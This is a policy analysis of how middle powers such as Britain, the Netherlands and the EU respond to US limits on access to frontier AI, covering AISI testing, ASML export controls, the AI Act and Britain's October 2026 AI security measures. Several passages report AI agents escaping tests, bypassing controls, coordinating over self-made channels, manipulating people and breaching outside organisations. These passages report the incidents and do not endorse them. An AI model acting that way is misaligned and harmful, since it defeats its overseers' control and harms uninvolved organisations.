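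Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official explained it by saying that the developers are American and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Andy Burnham had met Trump two days before Politico's report, on the trip that produced their AI defence partnership.

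*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could presumably still have bought access to any that were on general sale, but it would have lost the chance to report problems before release, and possibly its access to versions with fewer safeguards.

This restriction differed legally from the one in June. Politico described it as a request, and there is no sign of an export order behind it. But Anthropic had good reason to grant it, because the government had just shut down its best product and the Commerce Department had kept the right to do so again. Muncaster describes the restriction as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. The first reports concerned only AISI, though few other foreign bodies had comparable access.

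The length of the interruption is uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. This was 17 days after Politico's report but almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. The reason for the change is unclear, and no bargain like the one that restored Fable 5 is known. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain.

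On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced Argon on 30 September and at first held it back from the public. AISI may therefore have had access that it could not have bought. But the September reports had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not show that those two companies had started sharing again.

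Washington's request accounts for only part of the gap in AISI's work that autumn. In August, AISI had disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most testing.

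When safety testing stops, a government can no longer check a developer's claims for itself. Britain's AISI, with a staff of about 100, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). American testing can't easily replace AISI's work for other countries. CAISI, the US testing body, has agreements with five big developers and has carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But in June the US government moved CAISI's results from public reports to internal channels, according to Catenaa. AISI still publishes research, so when Washington denies it access to a model, countries with no testing body of their own also lose information.

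### The American case for restriction

The security argument for limiting access is serious. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Every extra organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. Defenders also need time to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds, so it makes sense to let them do this before it spreads. Anthropic limited its own release in April for the same reason. American officials had worried for weeks that someone could use Mythos against critical infrastructure, and in September they said they wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners.

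In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to a recall over a narrow flaw that it believed other models shared.

The argument is strong for Mythos and weaker for Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. It is weakest for AISI, which belongs to a close ally, employs people from British intelligence and had already handled Mythos in April. Its agents' misconduct in August was a fair reason to ask for better controls, but the American official didn't cite it. Washington can test first because the developers are American, but that doesn't explain why British testing at the same time would be dangerous.

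Politics probably played a part. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Governments have also changed how they talk about AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that officials increasingly speak of models as "capabilities" that need control, and that testing bodies in both countries have moved from "safety" towards "security". Britain adopted "security" in its own institute's name in 2025. The word may have made the work easier to fund, but it also makes it easier for Washington to treat a foreign tester as a foreign security service.

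### China is an imperfect fallback

Countries that fear another American order could turn to Chinese open-weight models, but the supply of new ones is uncertain. In July, Capacity's *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (2026) linked to a report that China was weighing export controls on AI and chips. In 2020, China added recommendation technology of the kind TikTok uses to its list of restricted exports. Similar rules for language models would leave other countries with the versions they had already downloaded, which would fall further behind the frontier each month.

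### Are middle powers safer together?

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) argues that middle powers have reason to worry about their cybersecurity as AI models improve, and that past cyber crises show they are stronger when they work together. The 2017 WannaCry attack fits this argument because a discovery in one country helped protect others. The malware spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, until a researcher in England found a switch in its code that slowed it everywhere.

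The 2026 restrictions posed a different problem because every country outside the United States lost the same models on the same evening in June, so none could share Mythos with its neighbours. Cooperation could not have replaced Mythos, but it could have given several governments a common backup system and spread what AISI had already learned from the model, if Britain's agreements with the developers allowed that. Coleman and Lawrence would rather make cut-offs less likely by giving Washington and the companies their own reasons to keep supplying Britain.

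## What can middle powers bargain with?

Anthropic got the June order on its models lifted by offering the American government things it wanted. Foreign governments appear to have had no part in that deal, although several control things that American AI companies need, including chipmaking machines, electricity and a European market of 450 million people. Such an asset gives a country leverage only if the country can withhold it without doing itself too much harm, and if the other side can neither find it elsewhere nor retaliate more severely. Few of the middle powers' assets meet all those conditions, and Dutch chipmaking machines come closest.

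### Why chipmakers need Dutch machines

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. A chip factory coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive layer, projects a shrunken image of the circuit onto it, and etches the pattern into the disc. It repeats this process for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light produce finer lines, so more transistors fit into the same area.

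The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, also sell DUV machines, but only ASML sells EUV machines, which TSMC needs to make the leading AI chips. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports sales of 535 systems of all kinds and total revenue of €32.7 billion.

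In principle, the Dutch government could stop exporting and servicing EUV machines until Washington guaranteed access to American models, but the threat would be hard to believe. Most of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo aimed at the United States would hit two other middle powers first. Factories could keep making chips for some time on the machines they already own, and the eventual shortage would hurt Dutch chip buyers too. Washington could also retaliate quickly, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, at an American firm it bought in 2013.

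### Washington's hold on ASML

American components give Washington legal as well as practical leverage over ASML, because American export law can apply to foreign products that contain American technology. So far, Washington has mostly got its way through diplomatic pressure. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that in 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, under heavy American pressure. In 2023, the Dutch government also restricted exports of some DUV machines.

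Between 2024 and early 2026, Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion worth of the DUV machines that were still legal. They can make advanced chips on this older equipment by exposing each disc several times, though this costs more and produces more waste. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way.

The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would close that route. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to their machines. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* lists five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, that could no longer buy the machines or have them serviced.

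ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of the bill by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27%, while Techzine puts it at 33%. ASML expected the share to drop to about 20% in 2026.

The Dutch government has spent much of 2026 trying to stop the bill. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, in Washington on 23 June. Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners eleven days earlier, and Fable 5 was still offline. The Netherlands has Europe's best bargaining asset, but Sjoerdsma had come to ask for a favour for ASML, and there is no sign that he raised the cut-off.

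The Dutch government hardened its language in the autumn. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with Berlin, Paris and the European Commission to try to block the bill. If Congress passed it anyway, he said, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports these remarks, citing Reuters, but it appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute. One possible countermeasure is the EU's 2023 anti-coercion law, which allows tariffs and limits on public contracts.

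By early December a vote was approaching. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten, appearing with Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the US MATCH Act's chip restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and Jetten then announced his own direct appeal.

This is coordination between middle powers over a chokepoint (a point in a supply chain that everyone depends on and few control), but its purpose is to let ASML keep selling to China. The Netherlands has restricted exports of ASML's machines at least twice under American pressure, and there is no public evidence that it has ever traded the machines for access to AI. Some Dutch critics, whom IO+ quotes without naming, say their government has let Washington push it around for years.

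The government's position is more difficult than those critics acknowledge. CSIS points out that Dutch and Japanese law ties export controls to an international agreement on military and civilian goods, so neither government can create new controls at will. The Dutch restrictions of 2023 show that this limit is looser than CSIS suggests, but new controls still take time and need a security justification, and wanting better terms from OpenAI would be a weak one.

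China can retaliate as well. This year it adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML may have to break either that law or China's.

### Chemicals, silicon and memory

Other countries hold smaller chokepoints. Japan leads in many of the chemicals that chip factories use, and in 2019 it restricted exports of some of them to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, and Liu cites the case to argue that using trade as a weapon fractures supply chains. The case also suggests that a chokepoint loses value once its owner uses it. ASML's finance chief makes this second point about China, where domestic lithography machines meet only about 1% of demand, according to CSIS. He has an interest in making it, but the Korean case supports it.

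Liu points out that China produces more raw silicon than any other country, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses. South Korea also has a strong position in memory chips, which AI systems need in large quantities to hold a model's parameters while it runs. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS expects the shortage to last into the 2030s. The shortage makes the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix about as hard to replace as any supplier outside Taiwan and the Netherlands.

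Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, calls industrial policy the "master key" to AI policy because governments create positions like these by funding and protecting companies over many years. Vietnam, for example, wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% within ten years. Liu wants "balanced interdependence", in which each country supplies a part that the others need and no country can pressure another.

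Her model for this is the supply chain for photonic chips, which move data with light. It links one company each from France, Israel, Sweden and the United States. The American company, a laser maker, is a problem for her argument, because if Washington can control Dutch machines through their American parts, it can probably control a photonics coalition the same way. Leaving out American suppliers would solve this but would take years and produce a worse product.

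Most of the owners of these chokepoints also did not sign the September statement. The Netherlands and Germany signed, but Japan and South Korea did not, and Taiwan isn't a UN member. The signatories therefore have the chipmaking machines but not the chemicals, memory or factories.

### The European market

The EU has a different sort of leverage because it can set conditions on sales to its consumers and businesses. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand information, evaluate models, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

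The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of 15% of its sales. For a large developer, the percentage sets the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and earns a fifth of it, €8 billion, in the EU.

- The maximum fine is 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion.
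- Leaving the EU would cost €8 billion in sales every year. The fine equals 15% of that, or about 55 days of European sales.
- If the company keeps a quarter of its European sales as profit, leaving costs it €2 billion a year in profit. The fine equals about seven months of that.

A company in this position would pay the fine and stay, but one that depends less on Europe might not. A developer with only 3% of its sales in the EU would face a maximum fine as large as a full year of its European revenue. A developer that makes no profit in Europe might save money by leaving. The law also unintentionally favors fast-growing companies, because it bases the fine on the previous year's turnover.

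The fine is also small compared with those allowed under the EU's data protection law (4% of turnover) and its Digital Markets Act (10%). A company might decide that an occasional 3% fine is cheaper than changing how it develops models. Taking a model off the market is a stronger threat, with €8 billion a year at stake in this example, but it would hurt the Europeans who rely on the model. Companies can also threaten to withhold models themselves. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

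The Commission is now preparing to use these powers for the first time. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

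The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both reported doubts in October about whether the law covers such cases. The Commission's best answer is probably that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks from their "development" as well as their sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

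The outcome matters to middle powers generally. If the Commission wins, a group of states with no frontier developer will have shown that it can police what happens inside an American laboratory. If it loses, its leverage begins only when a model goes on sale, and the September statement's call for pre-deployment testing has the same weakness.

However, market power does little against an American export order. A company that wants European revenue will try to satisfy the Commission, but it can't break American law to do so. Smaller markets have less leverage. Kenya or Norway could copy the EU's rules, but a developer could leave either country without losing much revenue.

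### Electricity and sites

American developers are short of places to build data centres. Coleman and Lawrence propose "compute for access" deals, in which Britain would offer favourable terms for hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If Washington restricted supply again, the companies would have capital in Britain and contractual reasons to lobby against the restriction. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post from the research group Forethought, makes a similar proposal and adds that foreign data centres would give the companies more bargaining power with their own government.

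Norway, Canada and the Gulf states are better placed than Britain to host data centres. Coleman and Lawrence cite a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because a grid connection takes ten months longer. They want the British government's new AI taskforce to have powers over the departments that cause such delays.

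Hosts also compete with one another, which weakens the terms each can demand. A company choosing between Alberta, Norway and Abu Dhabi is in a strong position until it builds a data center. The host then gains leverage because the company can't move the building. The economist Raymond Vernon noticed this reversal in oil and mining in the early 1970s and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Hosts gain less leverage this way in AI because chips lose much of their value within a few years. A host that changes the terms will soon have outdated hardware and need the same companies to replace it.

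Anthropic cut off its foreign customers within hours of the June order, despite strong commercial reasons to keep them. A contract with the British government would not have made the order less binding, since no contract obliges a company to break its own country's law. Hosting might have helped by making Anthropic's lobbying more effective or making officials hesitate before sending the letter, but that falls well short of guaranteed access.

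### Researchers and testers

Many of the people who built modern AI trained or worked in middle powers, but governments can't order them to stay. Aspen Digital says Britain attracts global talent but perhaps struggles to keep it. The best-known loss was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, calls the sale a major strategic loss that people at the time took for a vote of confidence. It recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such purchases. Britain has had that power since 2022, about eight years after the DeepMind sale.

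Testing expertise is rarer than research talent, and Coleman and Lawrence consider it Britain's main source of leverage. AISI can find faults that a model's developer has missed, so developers gain from giving it access. But AISI needs that access to keep its skills current, and the June order showed that Washington could cut it off.

They suggest using the same skills to develop verification technology, which involves chips and sensors and so depends less on access to American models. If the United States and China ever agree to slow AI development, each will need to check that the other isn't secretly training new models. AISI and British hardware companies could develop the technology for this now, and Britain would then have something both sides wanted. This is speculative, since no such agreement is close, but the work would cost little compared with building data centres.

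### Public contracts and data

Governments are large customers for most things but not yet for AI. The AI contracts that British public bodies signed from 2013 to 2024 were together worth less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. RUSI's paper on Britain and Canada recommends buying jointly to get lower prices and more bargaining power, but joint buyers probably have more influence over conditions than over prices. Several governments could agree to buy only from developers that let independent testers examine their models before release. That would give some force to the vaguest request in the September statement without requiring a new international institution.

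Data looks like a promising asset, especially the health records of countries with national health systems, which are hard to collect elsewhere. But a government can sell the same data only once to a buyer who keeps a copy. Storing data at home doesn't fully protect it either, because American authorities can use the Cloud Act to obtain data from American-owned servers abroad, as Liu notes. Holding a stake in what companies make from the data is a more durable arrangement. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, for example, has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design drugs, according to Liu. Google's parent company controls Isomorphic, so Britain is still the junior partner.

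### Specialise, align, share or hedge

The February paper for Chatham House sorts these options into four approaches to sovereign AI, which it loosely defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests.

| Approach | What a country does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Makes itself indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | A large bet on which parts will stay scarce |
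| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with others | European Union | Hard to coordinate, and still short of full autonomy |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan, Singapore | Needs scarce expertise and may make every supplier suspicious |

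The paper came out four months before the June order, which caused problems for all four approaches. The Emirates had aligned and the Netherlands had specialised, but both lost Fable 5 the same evening as everyone else. Countries that had hedged could at least switch to another model. Eighteen days is too short to show which approach is best, but the episode suggests that alignment needs the written terms and exit plan that Chatham House recommends.

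In September, Brookings argued for sharing as a way for middle powers to keep a choice between American and Chinese technology, without asking them to become self-sufficient. This aim is more realistic than independence and demands less of cooperation, because countries don't need to match OpenAI. They can preserve a choice with common technical standards that let a hospital or ministry change supplier, and with enough shared computing power to run an open-weight model in an emergency.

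Collective bargaining also requires members to hold together when one of them gets a better offer. Chatham House says sharing works best among states that face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. The September signatories, which range from Iceland to Bahrain, don't seem to fit that description well, though smaller groups such as the Nordic countries might.

### Exporters and buyers want different things

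Middle powers have conflicting interests in the MATCH Act. China's two main memory chip producers depend on ASML's equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting them off would push memory prices up further. Korean memory makers could gain from that, at least outside China, while Canada, Britain and anyone else building data centres would pay more. The Netherlands would lose equipment sales. A government that sees Chinese AI as the main danger might accept these costs, but one that treats Chinese open-weight models as its fallback needs China to keep getting chips.

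An embargo to win access to AI would divide them in a similar way, because the Netherlands would bear the retaliation while every member shared the benefit. The Netherlands faced retaliation from China in 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. The resulting chip shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico. Countries that wanted the Dutch to take such risks for a coalition would have to promise compensation in advance, and none has.

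Countries that control chokepoints also have good reason to make separate deals with Washington. The Forethought post advises middle powers to exploit America's need for their help in competing with China, and to secure continued access in return. That could be good advice for the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. But once each has its own deal, countries such as Kenya and Moldova have nobody left to bargain for them. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to bring the chokepoint democracies together before this happens.

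### What a joint model would cost

Some advocates of pooling want middle powers to build a frontier model together, the way European countries built Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. Chatham House describes interest in the idea as aspirational but growing, and names France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as possible participants. Some European pooling is already happening through companies, since ASML has invested in Mistral.

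Current public budgets are far too small for this. Britain's £500 million for domestic AI companies and Canada's £1.1 billion compute strategy total roughly $2 billion, which Anthropic would spend in about three weeks at its July to September rate.

The sum is more manageable when more countries share it. Anthropic is spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year. Split equally among the twenty countries that signed in September, that would be $2 billion each, which Moldova could not afford. But their economies together produce roughly $18 trillion a year, so if they contributed in proportion to size, each would pay a little over 0.2% of its output, less than the shares NATO members argue over every year for defence.

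The project therefore faces bigger obstacles than money. It would need American-designed chips, which Washington could refuse to license, and researchers whom the leading companies pay extremely well. Twenty governments would also have to agree on where to put the data centre. Airbus is a discouraging precedent. It began in 1970, bought American engines for its first aircraft, and took more than thirty years to match Boeing's annual deliveries. If a joint AI model arrived even two years late, it might be worse than a Chinese one that anyone could download for free.

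Pooling computers to run models would be cheaper than pooling them to train models. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to have enough capacity under its own legal and operational control to keep critical public services going if foreign models become unavailable. Several countries could share such a reserve. It would give them no say over frontier development, but it would weaken the threat of another cut-off.

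### The case for adoption first

Some analysts think the search for leverage is a distraction. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. RUSI's paper agrees, arguing that most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping don't need the best model, and that one near the frontier is enough if people build it into their work.

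Adopting AI has several advantages over building bargaining power. A country can do it without anyone's permission and without waiting for nineteen others. It benefits even if Washington never imposes another restriction, whereas money spent on bargaining power is wasted if the country never has to bargain. Most middle powers also own no chokepoint, and a country like Kenya can't act on advice to acquire the next ASML.

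However, adoption also increases dependence. A country that runs its tax system and hospitals on American models has much more to lose from an order like the one in June. Forethought argues that heavy use also protects a country, because cutting it off would cost the companies more. That is true of the companies, but the American government gave the June order, and its officials accepted the loss of Anthropic's entire market for those two models.

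Leicht had anticipated part of this a year earlier in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, where he argued that economic ties are enough while AI remains mostly a civilian technology, but that countries need strategic leverage once governments start treating it as a security matter. The events of 2026 look more like the second situation. Winter-Levy and his colleagues also find that controlling a chokepoint helps in almost every future they consider, and that it helps most in those where AI most threatens middle powers.

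Adopting AI and building leverage compete for money less than the debate implies, because data centres and chip factories are the main expense and few countries will build many of either. The two goals conflict more over how governments buy AI. The quickest way to adopt it is to sign up with one American supplier and build everything around its model. A ministry that insists on being able to switch suppliers will move more slowly and pay somewhat more, but it will still have a working system if an export order cuts off its supplier.

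## What did Britain's AI minister announce in October 2026?

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced four main pieces of work on AI security. The government would consider adding AI incidents to a cybersecurity bill before Parliament, plan for AI agents that cause serious harm, use frontier models to look for flaws in its own systems, and publish a list of areas where AI needs better technical standards. None of this gave ministers a new legal power, but a week later they asked Parliament for one, in a clause that may apply to AI developers abroad. Britain had not signed the September statement, but it was now attempting much of what the signatories had asked governments to do.

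### How the government came round to legislation

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security duties for providers of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, and for some of the technology firms that serve them. In February 2026 Narayan, then a junior technology minister, rejected amendments to it on reporting AI incidents, saying that the Bill did not specify any risk factors for reporting (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). This makes some sense, because a hospital that loses its patient records should report the loss whether a criminal, a power cut or an AI agent caused it, and a law that names no technology takes longer to go out of date.

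Few of his critics were satisfied. In a debate on 14 July, parliamentarians complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). The same month, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face after communicating through an unsanctioned message board. In August, Narayan was still defending voluntary testing.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds a good deal of AI research.

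Narayan addressed part of this in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. He described agents that had bypassed technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to access and sometimes tried to get people to act in ways the operators had not intended. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels they set up themselves. He also cited tests, published by AISI in May, showing that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

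He wrote that every incident had arisen in testing or development, sometimes because operators had deliberately lowered the safeguards or set a task that was impossible as written. He added that good security practice and full monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them all.

One of those operators was the government itself. AISI's incident happened in July, in a cyber test that had internet access by design, so ministers were dealing with a failure inside the state while deciding what to require of companies. If Narayan was right about good practice, AISI had not followed it, though the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's cyber defence agency, did not publish its practical advice on deploying agents until August. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published what it found, then added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, which is roughly what a reporting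 law would require of a private developer.

Narayan also noted that the organisations the agents affected had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. That fits poorly with his subsequent proposal to consider clearer or stronger protections in an assessment framework, a code of practice and NCSC guidance. Such documents mostly help organisations defend themselves, but the controls that failed in these incidents belonged to whoever was running the agents.

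### Inspectors without a law

Five weeks later, in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared AI with the mills of the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect the children who worked in the mills, but the laws achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws.

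The comparison applies in reverse to Britain in 2026, which already has inspectors, the hundred or so specialists at AISI, but no law giving them a right of access. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's consent, while AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Narayan urged companies to listen when their scientists warn of danger, and told them "do not release the system" if they can't control the risks. He could not make them comply. He did promise to legislate "wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office press release that accompanied the speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

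### Reporting incidents and near misses

The changes to the Bill were the only measure likely to bind anyone outside government. Muncaster reported from the speech that there would be amendments on three matters: reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk in essential services, and making sure that someone can properly review serious incidents. But in his written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said only that he was "considering" how to strengthen the rules.

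A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Aviation authorities collect reports of them because they are far more common than crashes and often reveal the same faults. An AI agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails would be an obvious candidate for reporting. Setting a threshold for reporting is difficult because a developer that runs millions of tests may see small failures of this kind every day.

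On 19 October the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Ministers write secondary legislation under powers an Act gives them, and Parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it. Most of the details a company would want, such as who must report, how soon and about what, therefore depend on regulations that do not yet exist.

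The clause may go well beyond reporting. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Smith (2026) describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. Smith argues that if a power company or data centre builds on an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the Bill as a "critical supplier", even if it has no office in Britain.

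Smith opposes the clause and so has reason to describe it as broadly as possible. But a power to learn from incidents does imply some ability to demand information from the developer, because a hospital that an AI agent has damaged can't explain why the agent did it. The power's reach will probably depend on the regulations and on whether ministers are willing to use it against an American company.

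The Bill's general reporting duties are more settled. An organisation would have to send its regulator a basic notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would also receive the notifications. The duties would cover incidents that compromise a system's security even if they don't interrupt the service. Data centres and companies that provide or manage digital services would also have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed.

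If an AI agent broke into a British hospital's network and copied some files without disrupting anything, the hospital would have to report the breach under the general duties, which apply whether or not AI is involved. Those duties would probably not lead to a report if the same agent attacked an unregulated company, or if a developer caught it while it was still trying to get out of a test. The AI amendment matters most for these last two kinds of case, which include most of what happened over the summer.

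The deadlines also start only when someone notices a breach. An OpenAI agent got into the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the breach was discovered only months later. A 24-hour deadline would not have led to its discovery any sooner. Narayan said that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

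In October the government also proposed limiting foreign access to information collected under the Bill. Telecompaper reports that ministers want to share it only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These include twelve of the twenty countries that signed the September statement, but not Japan, South Korea or the other eight signatories, among them Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. If the limit applies to AI incidents, Britain could send its reports to the United States but not to many of the governments that asked for shared reporting.

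### Stopping a runaway agent

The second measure is a plan for how the state responds when an AI agent causes serious harm. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the NCSC and AISI are developing it. The plan has no legal force and no deadline, and Narayan told Parliament only that the work would continue in the weeks and months ahead. It does have funding. In September he had announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to such incidents, but he didn't say how the money would be split between them.

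The Cabinet Office says a separate plan is needed because an incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. That is plausible, because an agent can work on many targets at once without stopping. Containing an agent means revoking its passwords and access keys, cutting its network connection or stopping the computers it runs on. British officials could order the first two inside a government department. Stopping the computers would usually require help from an American cloud company or AI developer, and if someone is running an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no company to call.

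So the plan has to settle who calls whom, and what happens if the company disputes that there is an emergency. Peers had already asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* on 7 September. Narayan's October announcements did not include such a power.

### Finding flaws in government systems

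The most advanced measure uses frontier models to search government software for weaknesses. Narayan leads it with Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister at DCMS, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. It needs no new law, because the government is examining its own systems. Narayan called it an "urgent extension" of existing work and said departments would concentrate on the systems at highest risk.

The figures ministers quoted come from three separate pieces of work. Narayan said a central vulnerability monitoring service had helped cut the time departments take to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. He presented this as the foundation for the new programme, so it isn't evidence of what frontier AI can do. Internal hackathons at the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found the 400 or more flaws. The Government Cyber Unit then ran two pilots, in which 18 departments used AI to find and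 address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 source code repositories.

That works out at about two and a half vulnerabilities per repository, or 75 per department. The press release calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, and the totals don't show how many were serious. A flaw that lets a stranger read tax records counts the same as one that an attacker could exploit only from inside the building. The drop to eight days is probably the most useful number in the announcement, because an attacker can use a flaw until someone repairs it, even if defenders found it quickly.

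Narayan did not tell Parliament of any new funding for the extension in October, though an existing plan provides £210 million to improve cybersecurity in public services. Jarvis is also to publish a National Cyber Action Plan, which Narayan promised "soon". The programme increases Britain's dependence on American models, which are the best for this work. The June order had exposed that dependence.

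### Standards and verification

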